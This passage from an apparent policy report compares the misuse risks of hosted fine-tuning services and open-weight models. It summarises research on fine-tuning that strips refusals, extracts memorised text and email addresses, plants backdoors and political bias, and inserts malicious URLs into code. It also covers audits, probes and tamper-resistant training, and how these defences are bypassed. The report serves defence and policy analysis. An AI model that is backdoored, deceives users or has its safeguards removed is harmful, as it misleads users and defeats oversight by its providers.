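|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 0% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 0% |

After 100 answers, the model seems to have memorised 39% of the chapter, although no answer repeated more than five words in a row. Real coincidences would inflate coverage less, because they tend to repeat the same common phrases.

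The results for individual books show that coverage and long passages don't always go together. These figures are for GPT-4o after fine-tuning on the same author's other books:

| Test book | Coverage before | Coverage after | Longest passage in one answer | Passages over 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Conversations with Friends* | 12.4% | 45.1% | 21 words | 1 |
| *The Corrections* | 5.5% | 26.3% | 20 words | 0 |
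| *Americanah* | 5.1% | 38.5% | 212 words | 30 |
| *Never Let Me Go* | 8.4% | 60.8% | 225 words | 117 |

Coverage was higher for Sally Rooney's *Conversations with Friends* than for *Americanah*, yet GPT-4o produced only one passage of more than 20 words from Rooney's novel, compared with 30 such passages from *Americanah*. Rooney's plain style may share more phrases with everyday English. Her novel also had the highest coverage of the four before any fine-tuning.

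The summaries may also have given away some of the text. For example, a novel might contain the sentence "Anna and Tom walked down to the harbour wall", and its summary might read "Anna, with her brother Tom, decides to walk to the harbour wall". A model that follows the summary could easily write the original sentence without having seen the novel. This nine-word match would still count, because the summary and the sentence never share five words in a row.

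In the current version of the paper, Liu and colleagues check whether summaries that resemble the original text lead to more extraction. They find almost no relationship, with all correlations between −0.1 and 0.1. But they measured extraction by the longest match for each passage, so the check supports the finding that the model reproduced long passages, which the critics accept. It doesn't settle how many of the short matches came from the summaries.

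The current version also has two controls for coincidence. Comparing pairs of unrelated books gave an average coverage of 0.9%, and comparing a book with the fine-tuned models' answers for a different book gave 11.1%. Both are well below the averages after fine-tuning, so chance alone is unlikely to explain them. But neither control rules out leakage from the summaries in the prompts, because in the second control the model was given a summary of the wrong book and could not have picked up the right names and events from it.

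The experiment with machine-written stories is another reason for caution. After training on them, GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3% to 19.4%, but its longest passage in a single answer stayed at 18 words. The model evidently gained some of that coverage by learning the task, and it showed no sign of better recall.

A better control would use a book published after the model's training ended, since the model can't have memorised it. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* uses this method for Llama 3.1. It pairs each test book with a newer one by the same author, removes any older text that the newer book quotes, and finds the highest probability the model gives any remaining passage. Only passages in the test book that score above that level count as memorised. Running the whole plot-summary test on newer books would show how much coverage a model can reach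 without having memorised the text.

Liu and colleagues also found that the books' coverage was closely correlated across the three models, with correlations of at least 0.90. They take this to mean that the companies' models memorised the same content. But a book full of common phrases would have high coverage on all three models even if none had memorised it.

Liu and colleagues do not report what the experiments cost. Generating a hundred answers for every passage of a book produces about 100 times the book's length in text. For a 100,000-token book, that is 10 million tokens, or about $150 at OpenAI's list price of $15 per million output tokens from a fine-tuned GPT-4o. The researchers also needed the book itself to write the summaries and to pick the genuine passages out of the invented text. This makes the method impractical for pirating a novel, so the experiments are more useful as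 evidence about what the weights contain.

The host's filter on Gemini kept working on a copy that a customer had fine-tuned. The copy sometimes returned an empty answer with a code for "recitation", and Liu and colleagues attribute some of its lower scores to this filter.

### Private email addresses

Private information is a more realistic target for extraction than a published novel, because the attacker doesn't already have the text. Pelrine and colleagues tested whether they could extract email addresses, which GPT-4 normally declined to disclose. They fine-tuned the model to provide them, then asked it for the addresses of 20 AI researchers who did not appear in the fine-tuning data. They confirmed that ten of the answers were correct.

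Eight of those ten were easy to guess from the person's name and the usual form of an address, so only two are good evidence that the model had memorised anything. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can remove the refusal, but it gives little evidence of how much private information GPT-4 had memorised. A model would probably also have memorised less about a private person, whose details appear in fewer places online, than about a well-known researcher.

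Xiaoyi Chen and colleagues had already extracted email addresses from GPT-3.5 and the much older GPT-2. OpenAI had published GPT-2's weights, so no one screens the data used to fine-tune it. OpenAI does screen fine-tuning data for GPT-4, and it rejected two of Chen's datasets when Pelrine and colleagues tried them, although it accepted Pelrine's own data.

### What training metrics give away

Researchers have shown that the training metrics a hosted service returns can help someone attack the original, unmodified model. One of these metrics, the loss, depends on the probability the model assigns to the example answers, so it reveals a little about the secret weights that querying the model usually doesn't.

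This route of attack exists only where the weights are secret. Anyone with open weights has far more information than a provider's metrics provide, because they can calculate the exact loss on any text and work out how to change each weight, or each part of a prompt, to lower it.

The leak is still a real drawback of offering fine-tuning. Other customers build products on the original model, so the leak can put people at risk even if they never use the fine-tuning service. A provider could report the metrics less precisely, less often or not at all, but honest customers rely on them to check whether their training is working.

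### Deceiving the people who use a model

Pelrine and colleagues also studied risks to the end users of a fine-tuned model. They trained GPT-4 to spread misinformation about Hillary Clinton, chosen because real influence campaigns had targeted her, and then asked it 20 questions about her. Before fine-tuning, 5% of the answers were negative. The share rose to 30% with the smallest amount of hostile training material, and to 100% and 95% with two larger amounts. A test with Donald Trump gave similar results.

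The model fine-tuned on the least hostile material may be the most dangerous of the three. Because 60% of its answers about Clinton were still positive, a tester who asked only a few questions could easily miss the bias.

Another version of GPT-4 that the team trained on conspiracy theories was also hard to test. On open-ended questions worded as in the training data, the share of truthful answers fell from 100% to about 7%, even for topics that were not in the data. On new topics, 60% of answers were truthful when the team worded the questions differently, and all were truthful when it asked for a yes or no with an explanation. A company that checked the model with simple factual questions might have found nothing wrong.

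The team also trained GPT-4 to insert a web address the team had chosen into sample code. The model did so in three of four attempts, which shows that the attack is possible, but four attempts are too few to estimate how often it works. A criminal could use such an address to make programmers download a virus or send data to the wrong place. In 2023, OpenAI's screening accepted the data for all these experiments, but current checks may be stricter.

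A dishonest developer can often deceive users without fine-tuning. In a separate experiment, Pelrine and colleagues gave a GPT-4 assistant a neutral encyclopedia article about Clinton and instructed it in a system message to misrepresent the article. Its answers were clearly biased. In comparison (a), therefore, fine-tuning may do more to hide a deception than to make it possible. A provider can read an instruction to lie in a system message, but fine-tuning puts the bias in the weights, so the provider has to find it in the training data or the answers.

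### When the developer is innocent

A developer may also deceive users without meaning to, for example by training a chatbot on past customer conversations in which an outsider has planted false statements. This is called data poisoning. Li and colleagues classify it separately from attacks through a fine-tuning service because the outsider needs no access to the service or the model, only a way to get examples into someone else's data. They say research on fine-tuning attacks most commonly assumes this scenario.

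A small share of bad data can be enough. The smallest amount of anti-Clinton material that Pelrine and colleagues used was only a tiny part of the training file. They point out that a dataset could contain that much by accident if a few users had hostile conversations about a politician.

A provider's identity checks and account closures may deter a dishonest customer, but they don't affect an outsider who has no account. Data screening is more useful against the outsider, because an innocent company wants to know about bad examples and will remove any that the provider points out. A dishonest customer who gets the same warning may try again with different data.

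Poisoned models can also be hard to detect. Li and colleagues describe backdoors, which leave a model behaving normally until the input contains a particular feature, such as a word, sentence pattern or topic. Ordinary tests miss the backdoor unless they happen to include that feature. But in their experiments, a kind of backdoor meant to carry over from one language to another failed completely on models with one to four billion weights, although earlier work had reported near-perfect results on larger models.

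Poisoned data can also harm developers who train open-weight models, and open weights give attackers more ways to reach them. Li and colleagues describe attackers who put a backdoor into an adapter and post it online for others to download and merge into their own models. An attacker can do the same with a complete model. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4o through OpenAI cannot be attacked this way because they cannot install a stranger's adapter.

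Developers who hold a model's weights can examine them for signs of tampering, which customers of a hosted service cannot do. But nobody can recall a tampered model once it has been downloaded, so every user has to hear about the problem and replace their copy.

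## Tests of the safeguards on each side

The case for hosted models rests largely on safeguards that the provider runs, which someone who holds the weights can leave out. A provider can step in when a customer uploads data, during training, before the customer gets the finished model, and each time someone uses it. The publisher of an open-weight model has to build all of its protection into the weights before release. Researchers have tested defences at each of these points, and none is reliable alone. The provider's checks can catch a useful share of attacks, but most defences built into the weights have failed against determined attackers.

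### Checks on the training data

Qi and colleagues ran their 100 harmful training examples through several automatic text classifiers. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 17% of the requests and 21% of the answers, Perspective flagged 4% and 17%, and Detoxify flagged 6% and 27%. GPT-4, prompted with the usage policies and a scoring guide, gave all 100 examples the worst possible score.

OpenAI's screening let the whole file through in 2023, although the company could have blocked this attack with a model it already sold. OpenAI seems to have tightened its filter since, as it later blocked the dataset that Zhan and colleagues had used. Google's platform still screened nothing in the 2025 attack tests.

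Stricter screening requires a large model to read every example and the provider to inspect data that may be private or commercially valuable. The trial with GPT-4 used only harmful examples, so it could not measure the rate of false alarms. Later research has also shown that even a good classifier is limited when it checks each item separately.

A provider can also add safety examples, which pair harmful requests with refusals, to every customer's fine-tuning file. Qi and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo with three of their datasets. The figures are harmfulness rates, with the number of added safety examples in brackets.

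| Customer's data | Before fine-tuning | No safety examples | Fewest | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 72.1% (10) | 26.4% (50) | 23.0% (100) |
| 10 examples of obedience | 0% | 87.3% | 43.3% (3) | 40.0% (5) | 13.0% (10) |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 21.8% (250) | 19.7% (500) | 22.1% (1,000) |

The largest additions of safety examples undid 76% of the increase for the harmful examples and 85% for the obedience examples. For Alpaca, which represents an honest customer's data, they undid only 37%, and increasing the number from 500 to 1,000 did not help. Even 1,000 safety examples made up about 2% of that file. A provider would probably have to add safety examples in proportion to the customer's data, and someone would have to pay for the extra training.

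The rate did not return to its original level in any case. The researchers expected this because OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to make the original model safe, and a few written refusals do not replace that. They did not study in depth how the added examples affect performance on the customer's task.

Someone who trains an open-weight model can leave out the safety examples. Fine-tuning software could add them by default, which would protect careless users but would not stop an attacker.

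### Tests of the finished model

The provider can also test a fine-tuned model before the customer can use it. OpenAI tests for 13 categories of harm, and in July 2025 Microsoft published documentation for a similar test that was still in preview.

Testing a fine-tuned model with ordinary harmful requests can miss a backdoor. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to have one. The resulting model complied with 4.2% of ordinary harmful requests, not far above the original model's 1.8%, but it complied with 63.3% when the requests contained the backdoor's trigger.

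A better test would look at the training data first and then decide what to ask the model. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) describes an auditor that can work this way, using the language model Claude Sonnet 4. The auditor could read the customer's data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, run a standard set of 330 harmful requests or a version adapted to the suspected attack, and write small programs. It then gave the training job a risk score from 0 to 10. The provider chooses a threshold and blocks any job that scores at or above it.

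In tests, the auditor examined eight malicious fine-tuned models and five harmless ones, 20 times each with each set of tools. All 13 came from OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose defences had not stopped the malicious ones. The threshold determines how many harmless models the auditor wrongly flags.

| What the auditor could do | Attacks found with no false alarms | Attacks found with 1% false alarms |
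|---|---|---|
| Run the standard harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% |
| Read the training data | 18.1% | 23.1% |
| Read the data and question both models | 5.6% | 20.3% |
| Use the full set of tools | 6.2% | 56.2% |
| Read the data and question both models, with a second auditor reviewing ten audits | 49.4% | 50.7% |

The test in the first row is the closest to a fixed test that a provider might run on every model. It detected few of these attacks, though the team had deliberately chosen ones that are hard to detect. The full set of tools detected 56.2% and caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time.

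These rates are based on little data. The team audited each of the five harmless models 20 times, so a single false alarm amounts to a 1% false-alarm rate. The team also found the best combination of tools by comparing several on the same 13 models, so a provider should expect somewhat worse results on new models.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate is a problem if attacks are rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 training jobs are malicious. The auditor would find about 6 of them and wrongly flag about 100 honest customers, so about one flag in nineteen would be correct. A provider could use the flags to choose jobs for human review, but could hardly close accounts based on a flag alone. Attackers may also get several tries. If the results were independent, an attacker with two accounts would have a 32% chance of being caught both times.

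Some of the false alarms were partly justified. A model that the team had fine-tuned on Kashmiri, a language with little training data, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers were incoherent and unhelpful. Egler and colleagues point out that a good enough auditor can get almost any model to misbehave, including a harmless one. They conclude that attackers could still often evade their auditor and that it is not ready for a commercial service.

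### Monitoring the model in use

An attacker whose model passes every earlier check still has to run it on the provider's computers, where the provider can use another program to read the prompts and answers. FAR.AI's researchers thought a simple filter on the answers would have stopped their 2025 attacks on hosted models.

*Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) tests a harder case, encoded harmful text. It uses Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model, as a stand-in for a hosted one and compares four monitors. One is a probe, a small classifier that works on the model's internal activity instead of its text. While the model processes a prompt, the probe takes the values from one layer, multiplies each by a learned weight and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1.

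| Monitor | Accuracy on encoded harmful requests | Accuracy on harmless fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 0–0.2% | 65.9–99.8% |
| A Claude model with instructions to look for encoded text | 45.8–100% | 83.0–99.7% |
| The fine-tuned model checking its own prompts | 87.4–99.9% | 86.0–99.9% |
| Probe | 96.8–100% | 99.6–100% |

The ranges cover seven encodings and seven harmless training datasets. The models trained on the harmless datasets received both ordinary and openly harmful questions, so the last column includes missed harm as well as false alarms. On three encodings that were not in its training data, the probe caught 96.8% to 99.5%.

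The third monitor also did fairly well, but a provider can't rely on it because an attacker who trains the model can also train it to approve the attacker's requests. The probe is separate from the customer's model and adds very little computation.

The probe's results are the best of any safeguard tested for hosted models, but they cover only one family of attacks. The researchers did not test attackers who know about the probe and try to defeat it. A probe also needs the right training examples, since one trained only on plain text did much worse on encoded requests. Whoever runs the model has to run the probe, so it offers no protection once an attacker has the weights on their own computer.

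The probe results show what a provider could do, and they can't be taken as a measure of what customers of existing services face.

### Training a model to resist changes

Publishers of open-weight models depend on tamper resistance. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with enough data and computing power can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make doing so require a lot of both.

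The usual approach adds a stage of training before release. One well-known method, TAR, simulates attacks on the model and trains it to do well after them. In simplified notation, it looks for the weights $\theta$ that achieve

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{A}\left[H(A(\theta))\right] + \lambda R(\theta)$$

Here $A$ is a simulated attack and $A(\theta)$ denotes the weights after that attack. $H$ measures how strongly the attacked model favors harmful answers over refusals, and $\mathbb{E}_A$ is the average over the simulated attacks. $R$ measures the loss of ordinary ability, and $\lambda$ sets how much that loss counts. Ordinary refusal training shapes only the model's current behavior, while TAR also shapes how it would behave after an attack. However, the developer can only average over attacks it has thought of.

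Another method, SEAM, arranges the model's weights so that a training step that improves harmful answers points in the opposite direction from one that improves ordinary answers. An attacker who trains the model to be harmful should also make its ordinary answers worse.

Providers of fine-tuning services can use this kind of training too. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) proposes a method in which the provider hardens one model before any customer fine-tunes it. The provider does not need to read customers' data, and the model costs no more to run.

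Developers of these methods have often tested them on different attacks with different measures. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models of up to eight billion weights, five of which had extra defences. For each pair of model and attack, it tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, an exam of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than a tenth. Without this limit, an attack can produce a model that complies with every request but has lost most of its knowledge. One small model's score fell from 59% to 18% in this way.

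The harmfulness scores come from StrongREJECT, the test that FAR.AI had used on hosted models, and range here from 0 to 1. All 21 models scored above 0.74 after the most effective attack on each. The undefended models with seven or eight billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. For 14 of the 21 models, the most effective attack was of a kind that FAR.AI had also used against hosted models. Smaller trials on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar results, so size alone does not seem to protect a model.

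The defences made little difference. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, TAR lowered the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76, but the defended model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the original. Part of that drop came from failing to follow the answer format, but most came from wrong answers. Another defence, CRL, preserved the model's ability but only lowered the worst score to 0.87. It helped more when the training data was harmless, lowering the average score from 0.35 to 0.26.

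The team then applied seven defences to three models itself and got similar results. Two of the defences cut the Llama models' exam scores to almost nothing, and the models were still harmful after an attack.

Another result is more encouraging for hosts than for publishers. Hossain and colleagues also tried a weaker attack, with a short training run and a small share of harmful data. A defence called Booster, tuned against this attack, lowered the harmfulness score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Against the full-strength attack, every defence they tuned in this way left the score at 0.82 or more.

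An API host can limit how long a customer trains and screen out much of the openly harmful data, while the publisher of an open-weight model has no control over either. The same defence may therefore be more effective behind an API than in a published model. The host's limit would have to cover a customer's total training across all jobs, because *Safety Anchor* (2026), which also studies fine-tuning services, reports that existing defences collapse under persistent fine-tuning.

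### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

TAR and SEAM are designed for attackers who fine-tune the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tests two well-known attacks that involve no training. The table gives the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered before and after the stronger attack.

| Test | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
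|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

TAR held up better than SEAM, but the figures for TAR are uncertain. The paper gives both 33% and 77% for what it describes as the same attack on HarmBench. TAR's starting rate on that test was also 29%, although the abstract states that the defended models started below 10%.

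The researchers tried 96 versions of the attack and counted a request as answered if any version worked, which favours the attacker. With a single version chosen in advance, the success rate against SEAM was 58% on BeaverTails, 84% on AdvBench and 8% on HarmBench. That is still a serious failure on two of the three tests, and an attacker can try more versions with little effort.

Both defences also made the model less useful. Its score on the MMLU exam fell from 68.0% to 63.0% with SEAM and to 47.4% with TAR. The share of harmless requests it refused rose from 0.1% to about 2.5% with either method.

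Kuo and colleagues propose training the model against the stronger attack as well. On a model with one billion weights and no other defence, this reduced the attack's success from 93% to 49%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 11%. On the larger Llama model, combining the new training with TAR reduced the success rate of fine-tuning attacks from 76.6% to 43.0% and of the stronger attack from 99% to 67%.

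The researchers attribute the weakness to the model's remaining ability to answer, which means an attacker only has to find another way around the refusal. The stronger attack requires the weights, which a customer of a hosted service does not have.

### Slowing an attacker's training

Another idea is to leave the model's behaviour alone and make further training very slow. The size of a safe training step depends on how sharply the slope of the loss changes. Let $L$ be the greatest rate of that change, $d$ the distance from the starting weights to the best ones, and $\varepsilon$ the error the attacker is willing to accept. In a simple, well-behaved case, the number of steps $k$ that guarantees success with the fastest standard method is about

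$$k \approx \sqrt{\frac{2Ld^2}{\varepsilon}} - 1$$

Raising $L$ ten-thousandfold therefore makes training take about a hundred times as many steps. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to raise $L$. The method enlarges some of the values in the weights and adds layers that cancel the effect, so the model's answers stay the same. Applying it to ten layers of gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, took less than 15 seconds.

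They then proved that an attacker who knows enough about the defence can restore fast training, with no drawback except a linear increase in the size of the model. The proof covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing training, including their own, but not data filtering, which works differently.

Rosati and colleagues consider their method useful mainly where nobody is trying to defeat it, for example to stop honest users from weakening a model by accident. They also tested earlier defences on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Those defences had lowered the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology to between 20% and 34%. At the highest learning rate, eight of them lasted 20 to 66 training steps before accuracy was back above 60%.

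### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can avoid the problem of hidden knowledge by leaving that knowledge out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on data without text related to biological weapons. They tested the models for this knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of questions used as a harmless proxy for weapons knowledge.

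The filter first searched each document for technical terms from a list. More than 90% of documents had fewer than two such terms and went straight into the training data. The rest went to a small classifier or, in the stricter version, were left out. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, and models trained on the filtered data did about as well as the others on general tests.

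The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material with 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of related scientific text. The models remained substantially resistant, and the researchers reported a more than tenfold improvement over earlier defences. Training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid a defence added after pre-training.

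The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. At an assumed $4 an hour per chip, it cost less than $140, so the computing cost of a longer attack would deter almost nobody. O'Brien and colleagues expect the main obstacle to be getting good training data. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect.

The filtered models could still use the missing information when someone included it in the prompt. When the team combined such prompts with fine-tuning, none of the defences it tested held. The models were small and had no chat training, and a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work. In a separate experiment, the researchers added false biology information to the training data, but this often raised the filtered models' test scores instead of lowering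 them.

Filtering also works against only some kinds of misuse. Casper and colleagues conclude from several studies that it can remove knowledge of a whole scientific field, but does not reliably prevent simpler behaviour, such as writing abuse or complying with harmful requests. A model can write a fraudulent email, for example, without specialist knowledge. It is also unclear whether filtering could remove the ability to attack computer systems without removing the closely related ability to defend them.

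Casper and colleagues report, however, that OpenAI found one version of data filtering ineffective for its commercial model gpt-oss. They suspect that the details of the method matter, but developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how they chose it.

API providers can filter their pre-training data too. A filtered model can still use information supplied in the prompt, which is a weakness of filtering, but a provider could take advantage of this by connecting the model to a database of sensitive biology for approved researchers only. The publisher of an open-weight model can't control who supplies the missing information.

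### Which safeguards need a host

| Safeguard | Does it need a host? | Cost to honest customers |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of training data | Yes | The provider reads their data and may reject harmless files |
| Added safety examples | Yes, to make them compulsory | More training, and possibly worse performance on the customer's task |
| Tests and audits of the finished model | Yes, to block a model that fails | Delays and wrongly blocked models |
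| Monitoring in use | Yes | The provider examines their prompts and may block harmless ones |
| Training that resists changes | No | More refusals of harmless requests and, with some methods, much lower ability |
| Filtering of pre-training data | No | Missing knowledge in the filtered field |

A host can use all six safeguards, while a publisher can rely only on the last two after releasing the weights. Before deciding whether to release a model, a publisher can still test how it behaves after fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

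The safeguards also affect honest users differently. A host can limit its most intrusive checks to customers who fine-tune, and relax them for those it has vetted. If a publisher trains weaknesses into an open-weight model to prevent misuse, every honest user gets the weaker model, while an attacker may be able to remove the protection.

The ability to combine safeguards matters because each covers only part of the problem. Li and colleagues found in their experiments that a defence applied in one phase (before, during or after fine-tuning) rarely worked against attacks from another. Safeguards can also miss the same attacks, so their combined detection rate cannot be calculated as if they failed independently. For example, all eight attacks that Egler's team used to test its auditor had already passed ordinary data screening.

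The earlier calculation, which used invented numbers, put the harm from a hosted model with fine-tuning at 5,000 units if the provider used neither audits nor monitoring. An audit that stopped 56.2% of the misusers who would have succeeded would reduce the harm to 2,190. If monitoring also cut off the remaining misusers after one week instead of ten, the harm would fall to 219, compared with 45,000 for the equally useful open-weight model.

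## Which services exist and what misuse is on record

OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service that researchers attacked in most of the experiments on hosted models. OpenAI opened the service for GPT-3.5 in August 2023 and reported in 2024 that thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. Other companies still sell fine-tuning of hosted models, though rarely of their newest ones.

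### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in steps. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there. On 2 July it also shut out organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027. On 14 January 2027 OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions, along with customers' fine-tuned versions of these models.

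OpenAI gave three months' notice of the January shutdown instead of the six it normally promises, and gave no reason for the shorter notice. The page's introduction to the full list of retirements says that OpenAI retires older models as it launches "safer and more capable" ones, but that statement is not about fine-tuning.

In an email quoted by Sawers (2026) in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, OpenAI told developers that it was ending fine-tuning because it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". It attributed this to newer models such as GPT-5.5 following instructions much better and to prompts becoming cheaper and faster. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's developer forum, one customer guessed that OpenAI was short of computing power. The quoted explanation does not mention misuse, so the closure is not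 evidence that OpenAI considered the service unsafe.

The closure still makes misuse harder. Since May, new OpenAI customers have been able to query models but not fine-tune them. An attacker who wants to fine-tune an OpenAI model needs an active customer's account, and can then train only older models, because OpenAI has confirmed that it will not add new ones before the service ends.

### What other companies offer

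Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, Foundry, and has not followed OpenAI's timetable. In February 2026, a Microsoft employee posting as davevoutila (2026) wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that current customers could keep fine-tuning both models. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* still listed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini in May, with GPT-5 in a private preview. At the end of that month, Microsoft moved GPT-5 fine-tuning to "gated" general availability, meaning it was a finished product but customers had to request access.

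OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and is due to retire it on 11 December 2026. Microsoft offers only reinforcement fine-tuning for it, which trains the model on a grader's scores. The attacks on hosted models described earlier mostly used example answers instead, so they do not directly show what a customer could do to GPT-5. However, OpenAI's researchers used reinforcement learning to stop gpt-oss from refusing, so the method can remove refusals if the provider's checks allow it.

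Google offers a much newer model for fine-tuning. In July 2026, the sample code in Google Cloud's instructions used Gemini 3.5 Flash, released on 19 May.

Anthropic's models are among the least available for fine-tuning. In July, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, released in March 2024. Amazon's customers could also fine-tune several of the company's Nova models.

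### Services that train open-weight models

Microsoft and Amazon also fine-tune open-weight models for customers, including gpt-oss-20b and Llama 3.3 70B. Tinker, a service from the AI company Thinking Machines, specialises in fine-tuning such models and became generally available in December 2025. A customer writes a short program as if for a single processor, and Tinker runs it across many graphics chips (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

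In its *Tinker* announcement, Thinking Machines dropped the waiting list for the fine-tuning service and added Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. In July 2026 the company released its first model, Inkling. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that anyone could download Inkling's weights or fine-tune it on Tinker.

These services let people modify very large open-weight models without supplying the hardware themselves. Storing a trillion weights at one byte each takes thirteen of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips, before any training begins. Few people own that many, though others can rent them.

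An attacker who uses such a service gives up some privacy, because the company holds the training data and knows which account paid for the job, much as when fine-tuning a hosted model. But if Tinker closes the account, the attacker can take the same open-weight model to another service or train it on rented chips, which a customer turned away by Google cannot do with Gemini.

### How the companies' policies compare

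The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators, including "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning". The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence until 3 June 2026.

| Company | Weights of its leading model | Hosted models that customers can fine-tune | Other weights it has published |
|---|---|---|---|
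| Anthropic | Private | Claude 3 Haiku, through Amazon | None listed |
| OpenAI | Private | GPT-4.1 family and o4-mini, existing customers only | gpt-oss |
| Google DeepMind | Private | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Flash-Lite and 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemma |
| Meta | Private | None listed | Llama |
| xAI | Private | None listed | Grok 1 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Private | None listed | Other Qwen models |
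| DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral | Published | None listed | None listed |

None of the companies let the public fine-tune its leading hosted model. Google's leading model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is not on the list of tunable models. The institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards in the models that Meta, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had published.

The main change since the Future of Life Institute's July 2025 edition was at Meta. The institute reported then that Meta had published the weights of its leading model, Llama 4 Maverick. Maverick's 2026 successor, Muse Spark, is private. In July 2025, Claude 3 Haiku was already the only Claude model that customers could fine-tune.

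The indicator is based on the assumption that a hosted model keeps its core protections during fine-tuning, while anyone who downloads the weights can disable them. This is true of filters outside the model if the company runs them, but not of refusals, since GPT-4.1 and Claude 3 Haiku, both in the table, lost theirs in FAR.AI's tests. The index also lists "safety mitigations" at Amazon and Google, but its sources are the companies' own pages, and the safeguards were not tested for the index.

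Mistral received the lowest overall score. It told Axios that the index penalises open-source work and that businesses can build their own controls around its models (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Honest businesses can add such controls, but the indicator concerns people who would leave them out.

Publishing weights does not seem to have decided the grades. In the group of indicators that includes this one, Z.ai got a C- although it publishes its leading model, while xAI keeps its own private and got an F. Mistral also got an F, and its model refused only 40% of the prohibited requests on the AIR-Bench test, where every other company with a result scored at least 77%.

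### Misuse through ordinary prompts

The index also lists major incidents that became public, and in those where people misused a chatbot, they needed only prompts. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about thirty targets and broke into a few of them. Anthropic blamed a group backed by the Chinese state, banned the accounts and warned affected organisations. Critics complained that Anthropic published too little technical detail for others to check its claims.

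Another case shows that closing an account can achieve little. In 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI had banned their account eight months earlier, after employees reportedly warned of an imminent risk and recommended telling the police. The attacker opened a second account, which OpenAI did not detect, and continued planning.

A ban may stop someone who misuses a chatbot through prompts only until they open another account. A banned customer who has fine-tuned a hosted model loses that model as well as the account.

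After a shooting at Florida State University, the state's attorney general opened a criminal investigation into advice that ChatGPT allegedly gave the attacker. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had provided facts available in many public sources, a claim about marginal risk that the company has an obvious interest in making.

The largest case by volume involved xAI's chatbot Grok. Researchers found that it had created about three million sexualised images in less than two weeks, around 23,000 of which depicted children. xAI at first blamed its users, then restricted image editing by the Grok account on X, but people could still make such images in the separate Grok app. As Grok's host, xAI could have prevented this misuse, but it acted late. The misuse required neither fine-tuning nor access to the weights.

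### Fine-tuning and open weights in the record

None of the incidents in the index involves a fine-tuning service or misuse of a downloaded model. The entries for DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral are about leaked data, privacy complaints and attacks on the companies themselves. This is poor evidence that neither kind of misuse happens, because Kapoor and colleagues had already judged in 2024 that open image models added considerably to the harm from fake sexual images of real people.

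A case of fine-tuning misuse becomes public only if someone notices the harm, learns that a fine-tuned model was involved, and publishes the finding. The victim of a fraudulent email cannot tell which model wrote it. The provider is better placed to find out, and when OpenAI launched fine-tuning for GPT-4o, Peng, Allard and Heidel wrote that the company monitored how customers used their fine-tuned models. But OpenAI's checks let through many harmful training jobs submitted by researchers, so they probably missed some submitted by criminals too.

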